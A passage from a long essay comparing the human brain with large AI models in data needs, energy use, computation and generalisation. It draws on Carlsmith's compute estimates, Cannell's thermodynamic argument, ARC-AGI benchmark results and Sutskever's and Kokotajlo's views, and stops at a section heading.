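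Byrnes and Knoche disagree less than this suggests. Knoche's list also includes continual learning and planning with a world model, and Knoche concedes that some ideas are missing, especially how to train a world model whose lessons carry over to new situations. They still disagree about whether programs like EfficientZero and Dreamer could learn from as little data as the brain does, given more scale and some additions, or whether the brain uses a version of these methods that nobody has published. The differences in imitation and wiring are real, but Byrnes does not show in this exchange that either one reduces the amount of data needed.

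More seriously, Knoche's account leaves much of the gap in data unexplained. The measured savings on text are about 13-fold, or perhaps a hundredfold for a small, heavily trained model, and they partly overlap. Knoche attributes the rest to the large amount that children see, which is doubtful given the abilities of blind people, and to priors from evolution, which nobody has measured. The unexplained part is weaker evidence for an undiscovered algorithm than it may seem, because no developer has yet combined the known methods in one very large network.

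Knoche expects that once the easy improvements run out, most ways of needing less data will require more computation, as they did for Mandal's team. Byrnes, by contrast, thinks the brain learns with both less data and comparatively little computation. If he is right, a brain is more than a large network that reuses its data heavily.

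## How far ahead is the brain in energy and computation?

To judge whether the brain learns with little computation, as Byrnes believes, we need to know how much computation a brain does, and no instrument measures that. Energy is easier to measure, but claims about the brain's efficiency often mix up four quantities:

- Power is the rate at which a system uses energy, in watts.
- Energy per task is power multiplied by time, so a machine that draws a lot of power can still use little energy if it finishes quickly.
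- Energy for learning is the total a system uses to acquire its skills.
- Operations per second measure computation. Dividing them by power gives operations per joule, where a joule is one watt for one second.

The brain certainly uses little power, usually put at 20 watts. Herculano-Houzel's figure of 516 kilocalories a day comes to 25 watts. National Geographic's *You're a Dim Bulb* traces the popular figure of ten watts to the poet Paul Valéry, and an expert on brain evolution told the magazine that it was close but a bit low. An Nvidia H100, which trained many leading models of 2024 and 2025, draws up to 700 watts. Epoch AI adds networking and cooling and assumes that chips average three-quarters of their peak power. On that basis, each H100 uses about 1,300 watts, enough to power 64 brains.

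### Energy for learning

A brain that runs on 20 watts for 20 years uses about 3.5 megawatt-hours. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took 310 gigawatt-hours to train, 88,000 times as much. The estimate rests partly on vague public statements by xAI, but no plausible correction would close the gap. Later models have probably taken more, since the power used by leading training runs has been growing 2.2-fold a year, according to Epoch AI.

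The ratio depends on what one includes. Ostrovsky (2026) reports in *What you need to know about AI energy use* that AI companies use many times as much computation on experiments and abandoned models as on final training runs. The brain's total also rises if one includes the body it needs, which uses about five times as much energy as the brain alone, and the hundreds of millions of years of evolution that produced it.

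The energy gap seems to exist mainly because models need so much more text than people do. If Grok 4 trained on 40 trillion tokens, as Llama 4 Scout did, it used about 0.008 watt-hours per token. A person who hears or reads 200 million tokens in 20 years uses about 0.018 watt-hours of brain energy per token. The comparison is crude, because brains do much besides language and part of Grok 4's training was reinforcement learning.

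A company can also copy a trained model, while every person has to learn from the beginning. ChatGPT had roughly a billion users in June 2026, according to Ostrovsky. Shared among a billion people, Grok 4's 310 gigawatt-hours would come to 0.31 kilowatt-hours each, which a brain uses in less than 16 hours. Training the model takes less energy than educating people if the model replaces the learning of more than 88,000 of them. If each of a billion users got a thousandth of what an educated person could offer, the total would equal what a million educated people could offer, more than ten times that number.

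The shared figure is the right one for an economist who wants to know what skilled work costs. It doesn't show which system has the better way of learning, because copying a trained model spreads the energy of its training run over more people without reducing the total.

### Energy for one answer

Published figures for the energy a chatbot uses per reply are mostly below one watt-hour. Google reports 0.24 watt-hours for the median text prompt to its Gemini apps. In *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling*, Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues used the speed and power of servers to estimate 0.31 watt-hours for models with more than 200 billion parameters, and 3.91 for replies fifteen times as long. Ostrovsky's figure of 0.6 is for a free chatbot's reply to a 100-word message and includes a share of the energy used to develop the model. In *Energy use of AI inference*,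 Mytton cites 0.34 from OpenAI's Sam Altman and warns that companies include different things and measure different workloads.

| Reply | Energy (watt-hours) | Time a brain runs on this energy |
|---|---|---|
| Median text prompt to Gemini | 0.24 | 43 seconds |
| Typical query to a large model | 0.31 | 56 seconds |
| ChatGPT query | 0.34 | 1 minute |
| Free chatbot, with a share of development | 0.6 | 1 minute 48 seconds |
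| Large model, reply fifteen times as long | 3.91 | 12 minutes |

Someone who spends 15 minutes writing a careful reply uses 5 watt-hours in the brain and 25 in the whole body. A free chatbot that writes an equally good reply uses about an eighth as much energy as the brain. For a question that a person can answer in ten seconds, the brain uses 0.06 watt-hours, a tenth of what the chatbot uses.

Agents that work for hours use far more energy than chatbots. A brain uses 160 watt-hours in an eight-hour day, enough for about 41 of the long replies in the table. An agent that needs more than 160 watt-hours to do a day's work uses more energy than the worker's brain, though it may still use less than the worker's body. So the brain does not generally use less energy per task, and the comparison depends on how long the task is and how fast the person works.

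### Estimating the brain's operations

In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith asked how many operations per second would be enough to do everything a brain can do. He consulted more than 30 experts and considered four methods of estimating the number.

He relied most on the mechanistic method, which counts the signals between neurons. A neuron sends out brief electrical pulses, called spikes, which reach other neurons through synapses. The estimate multiplies three numbers:

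(10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses) × (0.1 to 1 spikes per second) × (1 to 100 FLOP per spike) = 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

Most comparisons with AI assume 100 to 150 trillion synapses, which lowers the upper end to about 1.5 × 10¹⁶. Some neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, but the brain could not supply enough energy for all of them to do so. Carlsmith cites a calculation by Peter Lennie that an average of 1.8 spikes per second would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses. The low figure of one FLOP per spike treats each spike as a single addition of the synapse's strength to the receiving neuron's voltage. The high figure of 100 allows for synapses whose effect varies over time in complicated ways.

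Determining whether a neuron fires also takes computation. Simple models use about 10,000 FLOP/s per neuron, and a classic model that tracks the flow of charged particles uses about a million. For 100 billion neurons, the totals are 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, both within the range.

The functional method takes the computation machines need to imitate one part of the brain and scales it up to the whole, as Moravec did with the retina. Carlsmith gave this method less weight because the retina may be unlike the rest of the brain. The communication method compares the signal traffic in brains and computers. The research group AI Impacts used it to estimate 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, but Carlsmith had not checked that estimate. The limit method calculates the most computation that physics would allow on the brain's energy supply, which is around 10²¹ or 10²² operations per second. Kaplan told Open Philanthropy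 that using this limit resembles using the world's population to limit the number of fraudulent votes in an American election. He thought most of the brain's computation probably shows up as information passing between synapses, which supports the mechanistic method.

Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain, and gave less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed. He compared the exercise to counting the bricks in an old bridge, which shows how many are enough, though a better design might need far fewer.

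### How much does one neuron compute?

Carlsmith's range would be much too low if each neuron did far more than add up its inputs. In *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks*, Beniaguev, Segev and London (2021) tested how complex a neuron's computation is, using a detailed computer simulation of a large cortical neuron. They fed it random spikes through more than a thousand synapses and trained artificial networks to predict its voltage and output spikes to the millisecond. The networks needed five to eight layers. ELSC, a brain research centre at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, gives their size as 600 to 900 artificial units.

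Most of the difficulty came from NMDA receptors, channels that respond strongly to a signal only where other signals have already excited the neuron. When the team removed these receptors from the simulation, a network with one hidden layer was enough.

The seven-layer network has 9.2 million parameters, according to *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree*. If it uses each parameter once per millisecond, it takes about 1.8 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. Running one such network for each of 86 billion neurons would take 1.6 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, 16,000 times the top of Carlsmith's range.

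Nearly all of this computation was due to the choice of network. The network has no memory, so every millisecond it recomputes the neuron's state from recent inputs. In *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023) built a model with internal quantities that fade over time, much as charge leaks out of a cell. With 53,000 parameters, it matched the same simulated neuron. A version that first adds up the inputs from neighbouring synapses, as the branches of a neuron do, needed only 8,000. At 8,000 parameters per neuron, the same arithmetic gives 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s for the whole brain, about a thousandth of the earlier figure but still 14 times the top of the range.

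*Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* reports that human neurons are harder to imitate than rat neurons. But it used the same kind of memoryless network, so the result may partly reflect the limits of that network rather than the neurons themselves.

Even 8,000 parameters may be far more than thinking requires. The networks had to reproduce the simulated neuron's responses to random inputs, including any responses the brain never uses. Similarly, a program that reproduces every voltage inside a pocket calculator does much more arithmetic than the calculator. ELSC leaves open which of these responses the brain uses. Carlsmith also reports an argument from Dario Amodei, then an adviser to Open Philanthropy and now the head of Anthropic, that a neuron's branches can add only a limited amount of computation. The branches form a tree, so the places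 where they combine signals cannot outnumber the inputs.

Some evidence suggests that a neuron's branches do useful work. In one set of recordings from living animals, the branches produced five to ten times as many spikes as the cell body. Spikes use energy, so evolution would probably not have kept so many if they were useless. Neurons are clearly more complicated than the units of an artificial network, but the computation needed to simulate a neuron is a poor guide to how much a machine as capable as the brain would need.

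### Operations per joule

Rubin, Nvidia's 2026 generation of chips, performs up to 1.75 × 10¹⁶ operations per second on each compute die, the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic. These are four-bit operations, less precise than the eight-bit operations Carlsmith guessed would be adequate. A rack of 144 dies draws about 225 kilowatts, so it performs up to 1.1 × 10¹³ operations per joule.

| Estimate for the brain (FLOP/s) | Operations per joule at 20 watts | Comparison |
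|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 5 × 10¹¹ | Rubin does 22 times as many |
| 10¹⁵ | 5 × 10¹³ | The brain does 4.5 times as many |
| 10¹⁷ | 5 × 10¹⁵ | The brain does 450 times as many |

The National Geographic article quotes an older estimate, from the engineer Kwabena Boahen, that a computer performing the brain's 10¹⁶ operations per second would need a gigawatt. At Rubin's peak rate, the same computation would need about 900 watts. The energy efficiency of AI hardware improves by roughly 40% a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. If that continued, the brain would lose a 4.5-fold lead in less than five years and a 450-fold lead in about 18.

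Chips seldom reach their peak rate, though. Ostrovsky estimates that a chatbot's reply takes about 10¹⁴ operations. At 0.24 to 0.6 watt-hours per reply, that is roughly 5 × 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ operations per joule, at most a hundredth of Rubin's peak. Older chips, cooling and the share of energy used for development explain part of the shortfall, and chips are also idle much of the time until data arrives from memory. If the brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, its lead in energy efficiency grows to between 400-fold and 1,100-fold on these figures.

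A chatbot can still use less energy than a brain to write a reply because it needs far fewer operations. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a brain takes a tenth of a second to perform the 10¹⁴ operations a chatbot needs for a reply. In 15 minutes of writing, it performs 9,000 times as many, though most of them presumably go to seeing, moving and other things the brain does at the same time.

### Is the brain near a physical limit?

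Jacob Cannell argues that the brain is already close to the best energy efficiency possible for any ordinary computer. If he is right, engineers could hope to match the brain's efficiency but not to beat it by much.

The argument starts from a limit that the physicist Rolf Landauer derived in 1961. Erasing a bit forces a memory that could be in either of two states into a single state. This lowers the memory's entropy, a measure of how many states it could be in. Total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much, in the form of heat:

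E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At body temperature the minimum is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit. A brain that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second on 20 watts uses 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules per operation, nearly seven million times the minimum for one bit. Yudkowsky has claimed that the brain is about a million times less efficient than physics allows.

Cannell considers the minimum for one bit the wrong standard, because useful computation has other costs:

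- Random heat would constantly flip a bit that carried only the minimum energy. A reliable bit needs about one electronvolt, some 50 times as much.
- A synapse multiplies a signal by its own strength, using a flow of charged particles. To do this with eight-bit precision despite the noise, it needs about 2¹⁶, or 65,000, particles. This takes about 10⁻¹⁵ joules, so 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ multiplications per second take 0.1 to 1 watt.
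- Signals lose energy along the way. For the brain's million kilometres or so of fine wiring, Cannell estimates a minimum of about one watt.

By this estimate, the brain needs at least one or two watts and uses 10 to 20, so it is within about a factor of ten of the limit.

*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* disputes each step of Cannell's argument. A reliable bit must hold more energy than the minimum, kT ln 2, but a machine can in principle recover nearly all of it when erasing the bit and lose only that minimum. Physics also doesn't require multiplication to be analogue. The minimum energy for a digital multiplication of two eight-bit numbers is less than 0.32 electronvolts, compared with about 6,000 by Cannell's method. Moving a bit has no minimum energy, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using any. On this view,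 Cannell describes engineering difficulties, which a future invention might remove.

Cannell replied that the claim concerned only conventional computers, which lose the energy of each bit they erase, and agreed to say so more carefully. Reversible computers, which recover this energy, may never be practical, and hardly anyone works on them. The physicist David Wolpert made a similar point in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert January 23 2020* (2020). He also said that the brain's huge energy use is a reason to presume that evolution has optimised it heavily. But in Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel Spring 2020* (2020), the physicist Jess Riedel thought it very unlikely that the brain computes anywhere near Landauer's limit. Some biological systems use billions of molecules to communicate about five bits.

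The rebuttal is right that the brain is far from any limit set by thermodynamics. Cannell's narrower claim is plausible but depends heavily on the eight-bit assumption. One measurement that Carlsmith cites suggests at least 4.7 bits per synapse. At five bits, a synapse would need only about a thousand particles, and its minimum energy would fall 64-fold. Cannell answers that the few most precise synapses account for most of the energy.

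Even if every synapse operated at its limit, the brain might use more synapses than its thinking requires. Engineers can often remove many connections from an artificial network with little effect on its behaviour, and the same may be true of brains.

### How brains save energy

A synapse stores its strength and applies it, while a conventional chip has to fetch each parameter from memory. Cannell estimates that reading 10¹⁵ bits from memory three centimetres away takes about 3,000 joules, so reading them 100 times a second takes 300 kilowatts. The brain sends only neurons' spikes over such distances, and it has thousands of times fewer neurons than synapses.

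Sharing hardware among many copies of a model also reduces the power needed per copy to hold its parameters in memory. At four bits each, 100 trillion parameters take up 50 terabytes. That would fill the memory of about 350 Rubin dies, which draw about 540 kilowatts, so a single brain-sized model running alone would use 27,000 times the power of a brain. But the same dies have enough peak arithmetic for about 6,000 copies at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each. If all the copies used each parameter as it arrived from memory, the power would fall to about 90 watts per copy. This is a best case because every copy also needs memory for its own work.

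Brains also save energy by being slow. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, and chips switch about a billion times a second. Slow parts can run on low voltages, and neurons use about 0.07 volts, while chips use nearly 1 volt. The energy to charge a wire grows with the square of the voltage, so the same wire takes about 200 times less energy at the neuron's voltage. Low power also lets the brain pack its parts in three dimensions without overheating, which keeps the wires short.

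Finally, most neurons in the brain are not firing at any moment. A synapse that receives no spike does little, but a standard chip usually multiplies by zero just as it would by any other number. Some newer chips skip these multiplications, and others compute inside the memory, but the leading models still run mostly on conventional hardware.

Together these savings could easily account for a several-hundredfold lead in operations per joule, without any unknown principle. They do not explain how few operations the brain may need to learn. If a brain runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, it performs about 6 × 10²³ operations in 20 years. Training Chinchilla took nearly the same amount of compute, yet Chinchilla is far less capable than an educated adult. The brain's total is also about 1/160 of the 10²⁶ operations that Ostrovsky gives for recent leading models.

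The brain's silent neurons may also account for some of this difference. A model that uses a thirtieth of its parameters for each token can reach a given loss with about a sixth of the usual compute, which would cut the 160-fold gap to about 27-fold. The leading models also use part of their compute to learn far more facts than any person knows.

What remains to be explained depends on where the brain lies in Carlsmith's range. If the brain performs 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, 20 years of its activity amounts to more than half the compute of a leading training run, and the only real puzzle is how people learn from so little data. If it performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s or less, people learn from far less data and with far less computation, and no published method for training language models comes close to doing both.

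## Do people generalise in ways that large networks do not?

A network that needs far more data and energy than a brain could still be as general as a person, if what it learned carried over to tasks unlike those in its training. Some prominent AI researchers think learning carries over in this way much less in networks than in people. Better generalisation might be the hardest of the brain's possible advantages to make up for with scale, because developers can buy more data and electricity but cannot prepare a model for every situation it will meet.

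### Ten thousand hours of practice

In November 2025 Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who now runs Safe Superintelligence, told Patel in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". His example was a coding assistant that introduces a second bug while fixing the first, then brings back the first while fixing the second. Yet such models do very well on hard tests.

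Sutskever compares models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. Another student practises for only 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career. Sutskever suspects that developers unintentionally make the problem worse by designing reinforcement learning tasks that resemble the tests on which they want high scores.

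Sutskever accepts that evolution may explain why people are so good at seeing and moving, which mattered to our ancestors for hundreds of millions of years. But mathematics and programming are recent, and people still learn them quickly and reliably. He takes this to suggest that people simply have better machine learning. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive. People invented mathematical notation and programming languages, and probably kept the versions they found easiest to learn, so these subjects may suit abilities that evolved for other purposes.

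François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, defined intelligence in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its priors and experience. If two programs play chess equally well, but one learned from ten games and the other from ten million, the one that needed ten is more intelligent by this definition. Skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence, because a developer can produce it with more training data or hand-written rules.

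The Dwarkesh Podcast essay similarly argues that today's models can do thousands of tasks because developers included each one in training. Data companies advertise for people to turn old documents into polished Word files, lawyers to write realistic securities filings and consultants to draft market research. Patel also notes that open models trail the best closed ones by only a few months. Rivals can collect training data from a leading model's answers but cannot learn its training tricks that way, so he concludes that data must be driving most of the progress. The short lag is only modest evidence for this, because training tricks also spread through published papers and staff who change employers.

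If Patel is right, models should do badly on tasks that no developer has prepared them for. Chollet designed the ARC tests to provide such tasks.

### Puzzles with unfamiliar rules

Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-1, published in 2019, shows a few pairs of coloured grids. A hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, for example by filling in every enclosed shape. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Two people tried the original private puzzles and scored 97% and 98%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

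Larger models hardly helped at first. According to The Decoder, Chollet observed that GPT-4.5 scored only about 10%, despite being much larger than earlier models. Scores rose sharply in December 2024 with OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before it answers. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that o3 scored 75.7% with six attempts per puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024. Using 1,024 attempts took 172 times as much compute and roughly halved the errors.

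ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, has harder puzzles of the same kind, and at least two members of the public solved each one. The best entry in that year's competition scored 24%. By December, the startup Poetiq had reached 75% on the public puzzles by building a better procedure around GPT-5.2, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025). This cost under $8 per puzzle, according to the same article. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 scored 95.8%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

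ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small video games that come without instructions. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and has to discover what each action does and what counts as winning. The score depends on how many actions the player takes compared with people, and a system gets 100% only if it finishes every level in no more actions than the human baseline. The score therefore measures how much experience a player needs to learn a game, which is close to Chollet's definition.

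About 500 members of the public provided that baseline, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. For each level, it is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. The organisers originally used the second-best player's count, but ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that this made the baseline depend on luck. The median is easier to match, though it excludes people who never finished the level.

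In May 2026 the best models still scored below 1%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives GPT-5.5 0.43% and Opus 4.7 0.18%. Six months later, several models were close to 100%, although this depended on the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. The standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. A provider adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives most of the later scores on the standard harness:

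| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |

GPT-6 Astra, with the adapter and at its highest reasoning setting, needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 52% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected AI to keep needing much more exploration than people, even in games it could solve. This suggests that people no longer need less experience than the best models to learn unfamiliar games of this kind.

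People still do it far more cheaply. The 99.9% run cost $18,817. ARC Prize paid its human players about $12.78 for each game they tried, before bonuses. At that rate, the cost of the run would have paid for nearly 1,500 human attempts.

### What closed the gap on ARC?

Better memory explains much of the rise on ARC-AGI-3. With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% even at a reasoning effort of "none", 34 points above its best score on the standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* therefore objects to comparing Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol scored on the standard harness.

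Older models benefited too. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once the software preserved its reasoning and condensed its history.

In July, Zeng, Wang and colleagues went further in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. Their software had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against everything seen so far, and use it to plan. Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 together reached 99% on the public games, with no change to their parameters. The team reran low-scoring games with the stronger model and kept the better score, which inflates the total. Even so, the models already had most of the ability they needed but lacked a good way to remember and test what they had found out.

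Tiny networks have also done surprisingly well at the older ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained a small transformer from scratch in an hour and a half on a gaming graphics card. It learned only from the ARC puzzles, with the test answers hidden. It scored more than four times as high as GPT-4.5, though its score was on the public puzzles. On ARC-AGI-2 it scored only 7%. So new methods did most to close the gap on ARC, and larger pretraining runs alone did little.

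Part of people's original lead may have come from vision rather than learning. People see at once that some coloured squares form an object or that a pattern is symmetrical, while a language model usually receives the grid as rows of symbols. In *ARC Is a Vision Problem!* (2025), Hu and colleagues treated each puzzle as a picture to transform, and trained an ordinary vision network from scratch on ARC-style puzzles. It scored 60.4% on ARC-AGI-1, about the average they report for people. This is good evidence that the puzzles reward human visual priors, and that the early human lead exaggerated how much better people are at learning. It doesn't undermine the recent AI scores, because the models overtook people even though the test favoured human vision.

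A more serious doubt is whether the games were still unfamiliar. The scored games are not public, but the format is, and a developer could train a model on thousands of similar games. Outsiders don't know whether OpenAI did. If it did, ARC-AGI-3 would be one more task that a developer added to training, as Patel argues. Skill at still puzzles also does not seem to carry over automatically to games. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 83.9% on ARC-AGI-2 and 72.4% on ARC-AGI-3, while Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% and 2.6%. The harness may account for some of that difference, but probably not all of it.

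Marcus (2026) has long argued that AI needs to use symbols, and in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* he welcomed the model's use of them to represent the rules of a game. He called the model's robustness the key unknown and expected many problems in open-ended tasks. ARC Prize says that Astra's result is not proof of general intelligence, since the games have fixed rules and definite goals, which jobs rarely have.

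### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

People also seem more reliable than models at simple things. In the interview with Patel, Sutskever called human robustness "really staggering". He said that a 15-year-old knows much less than a model but would not make the mistakes that models make.

Small error rates compound across questions, as they do on long tasks. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, would answer all five versions of an easy question correctly only 86% of the time. People also get easy questions wrong if they answer enough of them, so a fair test would score people and models by the same rule. But a model that works unsupervised may face hundreds of easy decisions in a row, with nobody to catch the occasional mistake.

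Spending more computation on a question can narrow this gap when the question has one right answer. Extra attempts, for example, roughly halved o3's errors on ARC-AGI-1. Whether human reliability is evidence of better learning depends on the skill. Sutskever is fairly sure that by five he could recognise cars well enough to drive, although a five-year-old spends most of the time at home and sees little variety. Evolution could well have supplied that ability, so the example gives little support to his stronger claim that people have a better general way of learning. Reliability at a skill too recent for evolution to have shaped, such as programming, supports that claim more.

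### Proving what nobody had proved

In 2026 AI systems solved several famous open problems in mathematics. This seems to be the strongest evidence that models do more than repeat what they have practised, because an unsolved problem has no solution to memorise.

GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, which dates from the 1970s. The conjecture is that any network of points joined by lines has a collection of closed loops that together use every line exactly twice, provided that removing any single line never splits the network in two. Mathematicians had checked this for many kinds of network, and the new proof covers every such network. The same model scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, so for a time it could settle a question that had defeated specialists for decades but failed at games that ordinary people can learn. The later success with better memory reduces this contrast but doesn't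 remove it, since people managed the games without special software.

In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow could develop infinite speed. OpenAI's computer-checked proof shows that it can, if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

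Faisal also mentions a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that the mathematician Levent Alpöge produced while working with Claude. The hypothesis, proposed in 1859, sets tight limits on how irregularly the prime numbers are spread. It is harder to tell whether Alpöge or Claude supplied the central idea, so the proof is weaker evidence of what a model can do alone.

Some observers see these proofs as a sign of strength in a field where answers are easy to check. Marcus expected Astra to do best in such fields, and Faisal reports ARC Prize's view that AI can now work exhaustively through open problems once someone has stated them formally. A program that checks proofs lets a system easily discard thousands of failed attempts. It also provides a reward for reinforcement learning that a model can't easily earn with a wrong proof. No comparable program exists for checking a business strategy or a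 novel.

Checking can't be the whole explanation, though, because it can confirm that a proof is correct but can't show where to look for one. With ten plausible moves at each of fifty steps, there are 10⁵⁰ possible sequences, far too many for any computer to try. The AI systems needed good judgement about which moves to try, and they could only have got it from other problems, which is generalisation in the ordinary sense. Checkability also doesn't guarantee success, since Sutskever's coding assistant kept reintroducing bugs that a simple test would catch.

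The proofs therefore refute the view that models can only reproduce what people have already written. They are weaker evidence against Sutskever, whose claim is about learning. A model that has read most of published mathematics resembles his student with 10,000 hours of practice, and the proofs don't show how quickly it could master a field with almost no literature. Models' success is also uneven. For example, Astra solved two of 68 Erdős problems on a small budget. New training methods and more computation per problem have very quickly narrowed the gap between models and people in mathematics, and in some respects reversed it.

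ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027. The organisers intend it to test what they call the "invention gap", with tasks that require coming up with a new idea, not just applying known ones.

### Learning on the job

A new employee improves over months, but a language model's parameters normally stay fixed after release, so it begins each job with the same abilities, even if its copies have done that job many times. Sutskever regards this difference as central. He points out that people lack a huge amount of knowledge and rely on continual learning (learning throughout life). He pictures a future superintelligence as something like a brilliant 15-year-old who knows little at first but can learn to be a doctor or a programmer.

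Current systems make up for fixed parameters by keeping notes. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that tests its ideas about a game with short bursts of actions, then saves confirmed rules, rejected ideas and useful programs in files it can reopen later. The agent scored 75.56 on the public ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard using a compressed open model on a single graphics processor, without training any parameters on the test games.

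Astra behaved similarly when ARC Prize let it write code. In a maze game, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added programs for combat and for predicting how patrols move. It also wrote another to compare its predictions with what happened.

Notes and saved programs now work well for tasks that last hours, but it is much less certain that they can replace months of experience. A model can save only what it can put into words or code, and it has to find and reread the right note when it needs it. A skilled editor could not write down everything that makes one sentence better than another, and someone who read the editor's notes would not quickly become an editor.

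Sutskever suggests that people learn without a teacher because they have a good value function, an internal estimate of how well a task is going before it is finished. A chess player who loses a piece knows at once that something went wrong, whereas reinforcement learning on long tasks often gives a model no signal until the end. He recalls reading about a man who lost all emotion after brain damage. The man could still speak well and solve puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made terrible financial decisions. Sutskever takes this as a hint that evolution built emotions into the human value function.

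One remembered case is weak evidence, and Sutskever himself says that a model could learn anything without a value function, only more slowly. The ARC-AGI-3 results also suggest that models have acquired something like a value function. The games give few rewards and have no stated goals, so Astra must have been able to judge its own progress.

Scale alone has not narrowed this gap, because a larger model with fixed parameters still doesn't change with experience. New methods for storing and searching notes have narrowed it for short tasks. If developers find a reliable way to update the parameters as well, AI could overtake people quite suddenly. As Patel points out, copies of a model in different jobs could then combine what each had learned, which people cannot do.

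### Controlling a body

Sutskever thinks that robots can become dexterous after a huge amount of practice in simulation, but that learning a new physical skill in the real world as quickly as a person does is far out of reach. Robots' motors and sensors are cruder than muscles and skin, but the hardware is evidently capable of much more than AI achieves with it. Patel points out that a person can learn to operate an unfamiliar humanoid or robot arm by remote control within hours, using the robot's own motors, while AI has struggled with complex tasks even after millions of hours of demonstrations. The operator does, however, bring a lifetime of handling objects and probably some inherited skill.

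In the Dwarkesh Podcast essay, Patel says slow learning is why humanoid robots such as the Unitree G1 are not already doing useful work everywhere. That is probably too simple, because a robot worker must also be safe, durable and cheaper than the person it replaces.

More practice in simulation can narrow the gap between what robots and people can do. If Sutskever is right, it has done little to help robots learn new movements as quickly as people do, and people's lead is probably largest there. A prior from evolution is also most plausible for this kind of learning, because our ancestors were climbing and grasping long before anyone could speak.

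## What should forecasters infer from the brain?

People still learn new movements faster than robots do, get better at a job over months, and need far less text than a language model does. Daniel Kokotajlo argued in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021) that such facts are almost no evidence that human-level AI is a long way off, though some forecasters conclude that it must be. He reasoned that evolution would have produced a complex, efficient and puzzling brain even if a much simpler design could do the same work.

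### Birds and planes

Kokotajlo imagines two people arguing about flight in the late 1800s. The optimist thinks the main obstacle is that engines are too weak for their weight, and expects flying machines within a few years of an engine that matches bird muscle. The sceptic answers that birds flap, while the proposed machines have fixed wings and propellers, and that nobody knows how birds steer or soar for miles without flapping. The sceptic had the facts right, but planes flew anyway, though they didn't flap and were much less energy-efficient than birds.

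Kokotajlo's assistant then collected figures on historical engines. Power per unit of weight had risen steadily, and powered flight arrived at about the time engines matched bird muscle on this measure. Kokotajlo concludes that insight and experiment determined who invented the aeroplane, but not the decade in which it was invented.

For AI, the equivalent of matching bird muscle is a network as large as the brain, trained for as long as a human lifetime. Kokotajlo deliberately left "size" and "training time" vague, so it is hard to say whether developers have reached this point. The leading models of mid-2026 had about a twentieth as many parameters as the brain has synapses, but their training probably took more computation than a brain performs in a lifetime.

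Kokotajlo gives several reasons why evolution would favour a complicated brain even if a simple one ten times as large would work equally well. The larger brain would need ten times the energy and would not fit through the birth canal. Ten times the training would mean a much longer childhood, in which more of the young would die. Evolution already tests millions of individuals in every generation, so it can find clever refinements with few extra resources. Much of the brain's complexity may also serve to make animals want food, safety and offspring without adding to their intelligence.

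### How much evidence is a puzzling brain?

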